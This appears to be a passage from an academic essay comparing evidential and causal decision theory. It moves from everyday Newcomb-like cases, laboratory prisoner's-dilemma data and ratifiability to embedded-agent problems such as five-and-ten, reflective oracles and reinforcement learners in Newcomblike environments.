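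Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that rational people are similar enough to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He compared them to two bright children who do the same sum separately. Before either knows the answer, each expects the other to get the same one. Jeffrey objected that this expectation changes as a child works. Once one child, Alma, is sure that the answer is even, she expects the other, Boris, to write "even" whatever she writes herself. The objection is good if the prisoners can work out what is rational before they decide what to do. Hofstadter's supporters could reply that whether it is rational for similar people to cooperate depends on whether the correlation between their choices lasts until they choose.

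Knowing one's motives helps less here than in the tickle defence, where a desire the agent can notice provides all the evidence. Both prisoners know that they want short sentences. They share a way of getting from that desire to a choice, but each may not know which choice it will produce until he has chosen.

Information about other people can have a larger effect. Suppose a player treats every possible share of cooperators in the population as equally likely, as in Jeffrey's urn model. Her own choice is then evidence about the share. If she has already seen n other people choose, her cooperating rather than defecting raises the probability that the next person cooperates by 1/(n + 3). With n = 0 this is 1/3, well above the 0.1 threshold for cooperating in Jeffrey's dilemma. With n = 7 it is exactly 0.1, and for larger n EDT recommends defecting. But the calculation assumes that the other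 player is a random member of the population. If he is her twin, data about other people may leave most of the correlation between their choices in place.

### Voting

In *Newcomblike decision problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, suggests that voting may be the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably contains some people similar to any given voter. In an exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a voter values a win for candidate A at 100, a win for B at −100, and going to vote at −1. She thinks there is about a 0.0001 chance that a single vote will decide the election. She also thinks that 1–2% of A's supporters will reach the same decision as she does, for the same reasons.

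Under CDT, voting has an expected gain of 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, which is less than the cost. Under EDT, she should vote if her voting is evidence that raises A's chance of winning by more than 1/200, or 0.005. If each extra vote adds about 0.0001, her voting has to be evidence of about 50 extra votes, including her own. If A has a million supporters, 1–2% of them is 10,000 to 20,000 people, well above that threshold.

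However, the exercise assumes that all these people will decide as she does. Suppose instead she has 15,000 like-minded fellow supporters and is unsure what share of them will vote. If she has seen 100 comparable people decide, the formula for the prisoner's dilemma implies that her voting is evidence of about 146 more votes, so EDT still recommends it. If she has seen 1,000, her voting is evidence of only about 15 more, and EDT recommends staying at home. Polls and past elections provide much evidence of this kind, though perhaps not about people with exactly her reasons.

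### The same person on another day

An agent is usually more like herself on another day than like anyone else. Schwarz uses this to design a Newcomb problem that an experimenter could run. You swallow a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes, and then choose between an opaque box and both boxes, with the money going to your favourite charity. The transparent box contains $10. The experimenter says that you faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 if you took it alone then and nothing if you took both. You have also watched him predict other people's choices correctly, although they may have been actors. Schwarz thinks many people would give the experimenter's story a probability above 0.8. The threshold here is only 0.01, and even if you knew your motives, you would not know which choice they led to yesterday.

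Self-control has a similar structure. A dieter who eats cake tonight has some evidence that she will eat it tomorrow. If eating it tonight would weaken her resolve, CDT counts that harm too, so the theories disagree only if tonight's lapse is also a symptom of how she generally behaves. Suppose cake tonight is worth 1 to her now, and abstaining on any later evening is worth 5. If she considers only tomorrow evening, the theories disagree only if abstaining tonight raises the probability that she abstains tomorrow by more than 0.2. By the same formula, the increase falls below 0.2 once she has three comparable evenings in her past. But if she cares about the next 30 evenings, the threshold is an increase of 1/150 for each, and the increase falls to that level only after 147 past evenings. She can feel her craving, but that doesn't settle how often she gives in. Long-term resolutions may therefore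 be among the most common cases in which the theories disagree, if people are as uncertain about their own habits as the formula assumes.

### People who read our intentions

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Nate Soares argues that most human decisions that involve other people resemble Newcomb's problem, because people judge one another from facial expressions, posture and tone of voice, which are hard to control. He calls a decision "Newcomblike" if information about what someone will do has leaked into her environment, and would have been different if she had been going to act differently. The information need not be very accurate. Soares concedes that in many such cases the leaked information does not affect the payoffs enough to matter, so the claim in his title includes decisions where the leak makes little practical difference.

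Some of his examples also satisfy act-state independence. When he worked at Google, he needed about half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each of them according to what he thought would appeal to them. Each team lead heard the pitch before deciding, so approving the project gave her no evidence about which pitch she got, and EDT and CDT agree about her choice. The same is true of a stranded motorist whom a farmer lets in because she looks trustworthy. Once she is inside, stealing the silver no longer gives her evidence about whether he would let her in.

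Soares's job interview is a better example. A candidate with a confident manner gets a job worth $100,000 whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate with a shy manner gets nothing if she acts timidly, and loses $10 if she acts boldly because she is laughed at. A person who is going to be bold has a confident manner beforehand. Acting timidly is at least as good whichever manner she has, so CDT recommends it during the interview. EDT recommends boldness if being bold rather than timid raises the probability that she had a confident manner by even 0.0001.

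In a real interview, however, a bold answer can impress the interviewer, so CDT recommends boldness. Even when it can't, the candidate may notice that she has been blushing and mumbling. If she then knows how she came across, being bold gives her no further evidence about it, and EDT and CDT both recommend timidity. Knowing her motives is less useful, because she could know that she badly wants the job and still not know how she came across.

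Several of Soares's readers raised objections on the same page. One pointed out that a person's manner when others read her may have little to do with her final choice, since she could hear a new argument before choosing. Another thought that an agent who understands reputation does not need a new decision theory. This is right for repeated dealings, where cheating today makes people distrust the agent tomorrow, and CDT takes that loss into account. Soares says he partly disagrees about repeated cases, but defers the argument.

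John Broome's 1989 example replaces the interviewer with a whole population. A government can expand the money supply or not. If people do not expect an expansion, expanding reduces unemployment. If they do, expanding only raises prices, but not expanding causes a slump. Expanding is therefore better whatever people expect. But people are good at predicting what the government will do, so not expanding is a sign that they expected no expansion. If the four outcomes had Jeffrey's utilities of 0, 1, 10 and 11, EDT would recommend not expanding whenever g was above 0.1.

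Ministers may know their own motives, and if the public judges them by the same motives, this knowledge removes some of the correlation between policy and expectations. Surveys of expected inflation could remove much more, because they measure those expectations directly. A government that will face the same choice next year also has a causal reason for restraint, since this year's policy affects next year's expectations.

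### Medical signs and hidden desires

The smoking gene case has the right structure for a disagreement, but the tickle defence removes the correlation if the gene works through a desire that the smoker notices. Schwarz accepts one of Ahmed's extensions of the defence, which covers the case where the gene also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do so. The choice is then between not smoking and trying to smoke, and trying is no evidence about the gene.

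But Schwarz doubts that a rational person must know her own desires. Decision theory requires her to choose what is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that without being able to say what they are. In his version of the example, the gene causes a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. A woman without the gene does not know whether she has this desire. Not smoking would be excellent news for her, so under EDT she should give up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but it is hard to dismiss as unrealistic because many psychologists believe in unknown desires.

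Ahmed also argues that if the woman knows she would give up smoking because it is a bad sign, giving up would show only that she responds to signs, not whether she has the gene. A similar argument may apply to people who believe in predestination. Schwarz mentions Michael Resnik's suggestion that Calvinists face a real Newcomb problem, since a good life may be evidence of salvation without causing it. But a Calvinist who knows that she is behaving well only to obtain this evidence has reason to doubt that her behavior is a sign of salvation.

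People sometimes choose an action because it would be a good sign. Arad describes a 1984 experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that participants in a medical test chose actions associated with a strong heart, although these actions could not affect their health. This is evidence of how people behave, but it does not establish whether the actions still indicated a strong heart once participants had chosen them deliberately.

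### The prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) describes the design. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas and were told that they faced a different student each time. In some games they learned that the other student had defected, in some that the other had cooperated, and in some they learned nothing about the other's choice. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) reports that participants received no feedback.

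*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Its analysis includes 72 students, who each played 150 rounds, 50 under each condition. The opponents did not exist, although the students thought they did. The table gives the cooperation rates in both experiments.

| What the participant knew | Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
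| The other player defected | 3% | 19.9% |
| The other player cooperated | 16% | 30.1% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 35.9% |

People cooperated most when they did not know the other player's move. One would expect this if some of them treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence is useless once they know the move. In 1992, cooperation was 21 percentage points higher when the move was unknown than when the other player had cooperated, but in the newer experiment the difference was only 5.8 points. Its researchers excluded 19 of their 91 recruits for answering too quickly or too uniformly. Students who always make the same choice show no effect, so excluding them may have made the effect look larger. If all 19 had shown no effect, the difference would have been about 4.6 points.

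The students in the 2026 experiment were probably not following EDT. Given the average payoffs, EDT recommends cooperation only to someone who thinks she has about an 80% chance of making the same choice as her opponent, which is a lot to expect with a random stranger. The students also saw the moves of 100 supposed opponents, half of them cooperative, so by the end their own choices should have been almost no evidence about what the next person would do.

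Shafir and Tversky's explanation was that people under uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. They also discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something without really believing that they can. The 2026 study used choices and response times to estimate players' initial leaning and the strength of the preference that built up as they deliberated. When players didn't know the other player's move, their initial leaning was about the same as when they knew the other player had cooperated, but their preference for defection was weaker. Evidential reasoning could have this effect, but so could a failure to think through each possibility.

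Nasu and Maruyama explain the pattern by supposing that participants who do not know the other's move differ in how likely they think each move is, and that people with intermediate expectations may cooperate more than people who are certain either way. They prove that their model can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. This proof shows, as they intended, that the results are consistent with ordinary probability theory. But because the model can fit any such rates, its fit to these results is not evidence of why the participants cooperated.

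A related experiment by Tversky and Shafir is a useful comparison because the participant's choice could not be evidence about what she did not know. Most people said they would accept a second gamble, with even chances of winning $200 and losing $100, if they knew they had won the first, and most also accepted if they knew they had lost it, but most declined if they did not yet know the result. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* records a 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues, which did not reproduce this finding but did reproduce a companion finding about people who pay to know a result. A weaker effect for gambles than for games would slightly favour explanations that involve the other player, including evidential reasoning.

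### Routes, parties and penalty kicks

The ratifiability condition excludes a different set of everyday choices. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call a decision self-frustrating when settling on an option is evidence that another would be better. Such decisions come up when people try to avoid one another or a crowd.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes an exercise about a guest who wants to avoid Bob. She prefers party A to party B, and Bob wants to go wherever she goes.

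| | Bob at A | Bob at B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 5 |
| Go to B | 3 | 0 |

There is a 50% chance that Bob finds out where she is going and follows her. Otherwise he picks a party at random, so he ends up at the same party as her 75% of the time. Both EDT and CDT assign A a value of 2 and B a value of 0.75. A is ratifiable because Bob would be just as likely to follow her to B.

Now suppose that Bob has to leave first and predicts her choice from her habits, with the same 75% accuracy. Once she has decided on A, going to A is still worth 2, but going to B is worth 2.25. Once she has decided on B, going to B is worth 0.75, but going to A is worth 4. Neither option is ratifiable, though A would be if Bob's accuracy were at most 5/7 (about 71%). Even at 75%, EDT recommends A, and so does CDT if she starts with no idea where Bob is. So the ratifiability condition can also exclude a problem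 on which the two theories agree.

Drivers and shoppers who try to avoid a queue usually have less at stake. Suppose a journey by either of two roads takes 20 minutes plus 20 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, and a commuter expects an even split. Deciding on either road gives her slight evidence that others will choose it too, which makes the other road look better. By the formula for the prisoner's dilemma, the other road looks about 1.2 seconds faster if she has 1,000 earlier drivers' choices as evidence. Strictly speaking, neither road is ratifiable, but a slight preference for one of them, or a traffic report, would restore ratifiability.

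Bluffing in poker is a stronger candidate, because good opponents look for patterns. If an opponent detects a bluff because deciding to bluff makes the player's hand shake, the shaking is an effect of her decision, and CDT can account for it like any other effect. The instability arises when the opponent has already worked out from her past play that she is likely to bluff now.

In such cases a player could choose at random, but it is not obvious that people can. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tested this with football penalties in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). The ball travels so fast that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same time as the kicker. Palacios-Huerta calculated scoring rates from 1,417 kicks, distinguishing the kicker's natural side from the other side.

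| | Keeper goes to the natural side | Keeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

In equilibrium, kickers should choose their natural side 61.5% of the time, because the keeper then does equally well whichever way he dives. They chose it 60.0% of the time. Keepers should dive to that side 58.0% of the time, and did so 57.7%. For most of the players with enough kicks to test individually, success rates were about the same on both sides and choices followed no detectable pattern.

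So experts can behave much as if they were using the ratifiable mixture. This supports a theorist who counts mixtures as options and therefore excludes few unstable problems. But students in earlier laboratory games had mostly done worse, and professional players face the same simple choice many times, for high stakes, against opponents who punish predictability. A person who has to decide once whether to accept a job or leave a marriage has had no such practice, and may reasonably object to leaving the choice to chance.

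### How common are these cases?

Strict act-state independence must fail very often, because people who know one another form expectations about what they will do. EDT and CDT disagree less often, because the correlation between act and state has to remain given what the agent knows about her motives, about similar people and about the state itself, and has to be large enough for the stakes. Disagreement is most likely when a small sacrifice is evidence of a large benefit and the agent has little experience to go on, as in a first encounter between two similar people. It can also arise with a long-term resolution or a vote, where one decision is evidence about many others. Briggs suggests that one can avoid the disagreement by changing the description of the problem, which is plausible for most of the other cases. Adding the effects of reputation is often enough to avoid it.

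Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that looking for Newcomb problems misses another difference between the theories. He claims that in some ordinary situations the best act will not influence the outcome the agent wants, and that EDT cannot represent the reasoning that leads to that act. But he also says that the difference disappears if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like. His examples therefore concern how an agent arrives at her probabilities. They do not undermine the proof that, once she has them, the theories agree under act-state independence.

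Nobody seems to have measured how often these problems arise. The laboratory experiments recorded what people chose, and the penalty study recorded which way players kicked or dived. To count disagreements between EDT and CDT, researchers would have to sample people's ordinary decisions and ask, before each choice, how likely the important states were, supposing they chose each act. They would also need to know the stakes, since a correlation of 0.05 makes the theories disagree when the large prize is worth a hundred times the small one, but not when it is worth ten times as much. To count unstable problems, they would have to ask people how each option would look to them after they had decided on it. People may find such questions hard to answer, and being asked could itself change what they do.

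## What is excluded when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

When the Cartesian condition fails in everyday cases, it is usually because other people know something about the agent. For an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, the condition can fail in several ways at once. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat the game as a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, but Emmy has no such function for her world, because her choice of act is itself a fact about that world.

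| Fact about an embedded agent | Example | Version of the Cartesian condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is smaller than its world | Emmy cannot store a complete model of a world that contains her | None directly |
| The world can contain copies of it | Another robot runs the same program | Act-state independence |
| Others can simulate or read it | An employer runs its program before hiring it | *Acts only* |
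| The world can alter it | A fault changes how it reasons | *Separate channels* |
| It can reason about itself | It works out from its own program what it will do | *No self-prediction* |

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, so the true description of her world is not among the hypotheses she can consider. Demski and Garrabrant warn that her probabilities may then swing back and forth forever. All known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that it initially gives the true environment nonzero probability, which Emmy cannot do. A world much larger than Emmy also has room for other agents like her.

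Programs are easy to copy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the most-used internal platform of the AI company Anthropic. Like the two robots of the same design, copies that never communicate can satisfy *acts only* while violating act-state independence.

*Acts only* can fail even if nobody inspects the agent's program. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing, so under CDT she shows it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average.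 If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Bob's response to a hidden card therefore depends on Alice's policy, including what she would have done with a different card.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) use this kind of dependence to test agents for self-reflection in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its score can measure self-reflection.

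Alteration is easier to handle when it results from the agent's own act. Suppose a woman at a party wonders whether to have another drink before driving home. AIXI's rule assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so by that rule she should expect to drive perfectly however much she drinks. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI believes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Demski and Garrabrant recommend treating one's future self as part of the environment. If the woman does so, her worse driving is an ordinary effect of the drink, and a Cartesian theory can give her good advice about whether to have it. This approach does not help if something alters her while she is deliberating.

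### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can cause trouble even in a problem with no copies, predictors or hidden states. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. A Cartesian theory compares $5 with $10 and recommends taking the $10.

Now suppose the agent knows its own program and is already certain that it will take the $5. The value of taking the $10 is then undefined in EDT, because the agent cannot condition on an act with probability zero.

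An agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own source code and its world's. It spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. This seems safe because it is hard to see how anyone could prove that $5 is the better choice.

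Let P be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own logic can establish this from the two source codes.
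5. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.

So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. More thinking does not help, because the agent has made no logical error. "If I take $10, I get $0" is true of this agent, but only because it never takes the $10. The agent goes wrong by treating that sentence as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

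Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proof about what each act yields, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world's program paid the same amounts after a long, complicated calculation, the misleading proof could be shorter than the correct one.

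A little uncertainty is not enough to solve the problem either. An agent unsure whether its hardware works might give some probability to taking the $10. But if it would take the $10 only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it might expect the damage to have other bad consequences and avoid the $10 for that reason.

A better remedy is to make the agent try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. It then learns from experience that taking the $10 yields $10. However, doing something rarely can have different results from doing it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her program. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft but would not hire someone who steals regularly. An applicant who learned only from her random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable, even though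 a policy of stealing would lose her the job.

People take the $10 without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may think "I'd have to be blind", but they still see that they would have less money. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* suggests a way to describe what they do, by distinguishing two views. The embedded view is that of an agent who knows which decision theory it follows, and can therefore use the theory as evidence about what it will do. The external view is that of an observer who uses a decision theory to compare different agents in the same situation, whether or not those agents follow the theory. The observer can compare a program that takes the $5 with one that takes the $10 and see at once which does better.

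The external view restores the Cartesian condition by putting the agent's choice outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant think this step solves most of the problem. An outsider can swap one program for another because she has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, but an agent inside the world has to find that separation itself.

A theorist could exclude the five-and-ten problem by adopting *no self-prediction*, but that would be odd because the problem has an obvious right answer. She could instead tell designers to stop the agent from using facts about its own acts while it deliberates, much as Joyce allows people to ignore evidence about what they will do. The agent would then take the $10. But the ban would have to cover everything the agent could use to infer its act, such as its source code or the behaviour of a copy in the next room, and an embedded agent may need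 that information for other purposes.

### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor found a way for an evidential agent to take the $10 without such a ban. Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The agent asks whether success is more likely given one act or the other, and takes the act that the oracle's answer indicates. The oracle's answers must be accurate about a world that they affect through the agent's choice.

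Let success mean getting $10. If the agent never takes the $10, the probability of success given taking it is undefined, so an oracle can give any answer without being inaccurate, including one that favours the $5. The agent then takes the $5, and no fact contradicts the answer.

Taylor noticed that this arrangement is fragile. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the agent took the $10, the probability of success given that act would be exactly 1, and the oracle would have to favour it. She therefore accepts a pattern of answers only if it is the limit of a series of patterns in which every possible answer has positive probability. In each pattern in the series, success is certain given the $10 and impossible given the $5, so in the limit the agent always takes the $10 and never has to take the $5 as an experiment. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an acceptable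 pattern exists.

The method resembles trembling-hand perfection in game theory, which accepts an equilibrium only if it survives the possibility of small mistakes. The solution works for a single choice between two acts, but it can fail when one choice follows another. Suppose two agents want to maximize a shared payoff. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In the series of patterns, let the second agent choose 1 with a tiny probability h, and let the first agent end the game in 90% of the cases in which the second would choose 1. The expected payoff given that the second agent chooses 1 is then 0.1, so the second agent prefers 1/2. As h shrinks to zero, so does the chance that the first agent ends the game, but the conditional payoff stays at 0.1. Taylor's rule therefore accepts a pattern in which the agents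 always receive 1/2 although they could have had 1.

### What learners settle on

Real learning programs have no oracle and must estimate the value of each act from experience. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car that learns whether to drive carefully. If the car chooses a style at random each morning, other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, and it has fewer accidents on careful days. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, some drivers cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. As with the security guard, the random trials do not show how well a policy will work once the car always follows it.

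Bell and his co-authors call a problem of this kind a Newcomblike decision process. It has states, acts, rewards and rules for moving between states, as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem does, but the rewards and moves may depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. *Acts only* therefore fails. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. The opaque box then holds 10, and the transparent box always holds 5. The expected rewards are

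one box: 10x

both boxes: 10x + 5.

Averaged over the agent's choices, the policy earns x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But at any given x, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

The learners are value-based, which means they estimate the reward for each act. After performing an act, a learner moves its estimate for that act part of the way towards the reward received. For example, if the estimate is 6, the reward is 10 and the learner moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 6.4. The learner usually performs the act with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another.

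Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. They assume that the learner eventually almost always chooses acts with the highest estimates, and that these estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other act were better under the settled policy, that act would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so the learner cannot settle on the policy that earns most.

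The loss can be much larger. In another of their problems, the agent chooses act A with probability x and act B otherwise. B earns −100(x − 1/2)², and A always earns 1 more. The best policy is to choose A with probability 0.505, which earns about 0.5 on average. But A looks better than B at every x, so the only ratifiable policy is always to choose A, which earns −24.

A learner that stops exploring may escape this result. If it always takes one box, it never discovers that taking both would pay more. Bell and his co-authors prove that the policies such a learner can settle on need only be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the acts they select are equally good. Every policy that always selects the same act, including always taking one box, is weakly ratifiable because it selects no other act to compare.

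It also matters whether the predictor responds to individual acts or to policies. Suppose he foresees each act with 90% accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way he fails to foresee. Taking one box then earns 9 on average, and taking both earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The learner can treat this as an ordinary problem and will learn to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the acts with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who responds to policies is more realistic for AI, since anyone who knows a program's source code may be able to foresee its probabilities without foreseeing each choice.

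What the learner chooses also depends on what it evaluates. The paper cites earlier work on learners that estimate the value of whole policies and come to prefer the one with the highest evidential expected utility. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare a value of 10 for taking one box with 5 for taking both, and would always take one box.

### When learners do not settle

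A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. Bell and his co-authors prove this with Kakutani's theorem, which Halpern also uses in his proof about mixed strategies. But a learner may never reach one.

An ε-greedy learner performs the act with the highest estimated value, except for a small proportion ε of the time, when it tries another. In the symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. But an ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, which makes Death more likely to be there, so the learner never settles.

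A softmax learner can mix its acts more evenly. It gives every act some probability, and acts with higher estimates get more. As a parameter called the "temperature" falls, small differences between estimates matter more, and the learner concentrates on the acts with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5, meeting him in Damascus earns 0, and escaping him earns 10. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability y, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5y and Damascus is worth 10y. These are equal at y = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

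Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and one ratifiable policy, an even mixture of all three. Whenever a softmax learner gets close to this mixture, the rewards push it away again, and Bell and colleagues prove that it will almost surely never settle on any policy.

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a variant of rock-paper-scissors may have the same effect. The learner plays an opponent who uses the same probabilities as it does, and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, both kinds of learner kept moving from one act to another, and the ε-greedy learner's swings lasted longer and longer. Bell et al. conjecture that neither learner settles, but have not proved it.

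These results make ratifiability useful for describing learners. Someone who knows that a program compares acts by their average rewards can rule out in advance that it will settle on an unratifiable policy. The results give much less support to ratifiability as a norm. A learner settles on taking both boxes because it compares acts and keeps exploring, and it would do so whether or not taking both boxes was rational. A causal decision theorist can say that the learner has learned the right lesson about each choice, and a one-boxer can answer that it earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

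The results also don't show that decision theory should cover only problems with a ratifiable option. The Repellor Problem has a ratifiable option that the learner cannot reach. In the problem where A always earns 1 more than B, settling on the only ratifiable policy is disastrous. A designer who wants a good self-driving car has to check how well its policy performs, even if the car has stopped changing that policy.

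### Reasoning about agents of the same size

Bell's learners do not try to predict other agents in detail, but an embedded agent may need to. AIXI cannot represent another AIXI, and two ordinary programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish, because the first has to run the second, which has to run the first.

A Bayesian agent can learn another agent's policy if it initially gives that policy some positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how hard this is to arrange for two such agents. Suppose each considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, and then always defect", where t can be infinite. The best response to any beliefs about these policies also has this form,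 so each agent's actual policy is one that the other considered possible. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither considered, so adding hypotheses can make each agent too complicated for the other to predict.

Leike and his co-authors solve the problem with a reflective oracle. An agent can ask this oracle whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p, even if that program also queries the oracle. For example, a program could ask whether it is itself more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever the oracle reports as less likely. Either definite answer would be false, so the oracle answers at random with equal chances, which makes each output equally likely. The oracle may randomise only when the true probability is exactly p or when the program might never produce an output.

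With this oracle, they construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the policies of Bayesian agents who reason about the whole class. Agents of equal power can therefore predict one another. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can approximate it ever more closely, although there is no way to determine how close the approximation is at any stage.

Accurate prediction is not enough for good choices. If an agent is also unsure about its environment, it may avoid an act that it wrongly thinks could do permanent harm, and so never discover its mistake. Leike and colleagues prove a better result for agents that use Thompson sampling. These agents pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. In any computable environment, they eventually come as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium.

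Reflective oracles remove the assumption that the agent is larger than everything else in its world, but they do not by themselves remove the Cartesian condition. An agent with a reflective oracle can still treat its policy as separate from the environment and its act as no evidence about what others will do. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, but they regard its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation and note that it is unclear how the model would treat an agent that improves itself.

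### Agents that predict their own acts

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can undermine very simple learning. In one environment, the agent's act is either 0 or 1, and the reward always equals the act. AIXI soon learns this pattern, but for some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI gave to the rewards it has received falls towards zero as the game goes on. This can happen because the acts themselves can add weight to hypotheses that are wrong about rewards.

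They note that joint AIXI might never choose one of these sequences itself. Rescaling its predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment. But no one has proved that joint AIXI learns to act well when it chooses its own acts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and the oracles ensure that the true universe is among these hypotheses. An agent's predictions then become accurate about what actually happens, even when other agents are also learning.

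These agents also expect others to resemble them. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Suppose each agent's program takes 20 bits, but the instruction "run the same program again" takes 5. A universe with two copies then needs 15 fewer bits than one in which the second agent runs a particular unrelated program, so it gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight. Agents can also be similar because they have a common origin or have found the same solution to a task.

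Because of these expectations, an agent's own act is evidence about what similar agents will do. Agents in this framework choose by EDT, and they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The paper proves that groups of them approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. Nash equilibrium does not account for these correlations.

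The framework gives an embedded agent good reason to expect that its acts will be evidence about the world, and therefore that act-state independence will often fail. It gives weaker support to EDT, because a causal decision theorist could accept the same beliefs and still defect. An agent can also be in a subjective equilibrium while holding false beliefs about acts it never performs, since nothing that happens will correct them. The agent that keeps taking $5 has the same problem.

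### Is a Cartesian model good enough?

Cole Wyeth has defended Cartesian models by arranging theories of rationality in three levels. Theories of action, such as CDT and AIXI, are at the top. They separate the agent from the world and are used to determine which act is best. Theories of policy, in the middle, allow the environment to respond to how the agent is disposed to act. Theories of agents, at the bottom, concern which program is best to run on a particular machine in a world that can damage or change the machine.

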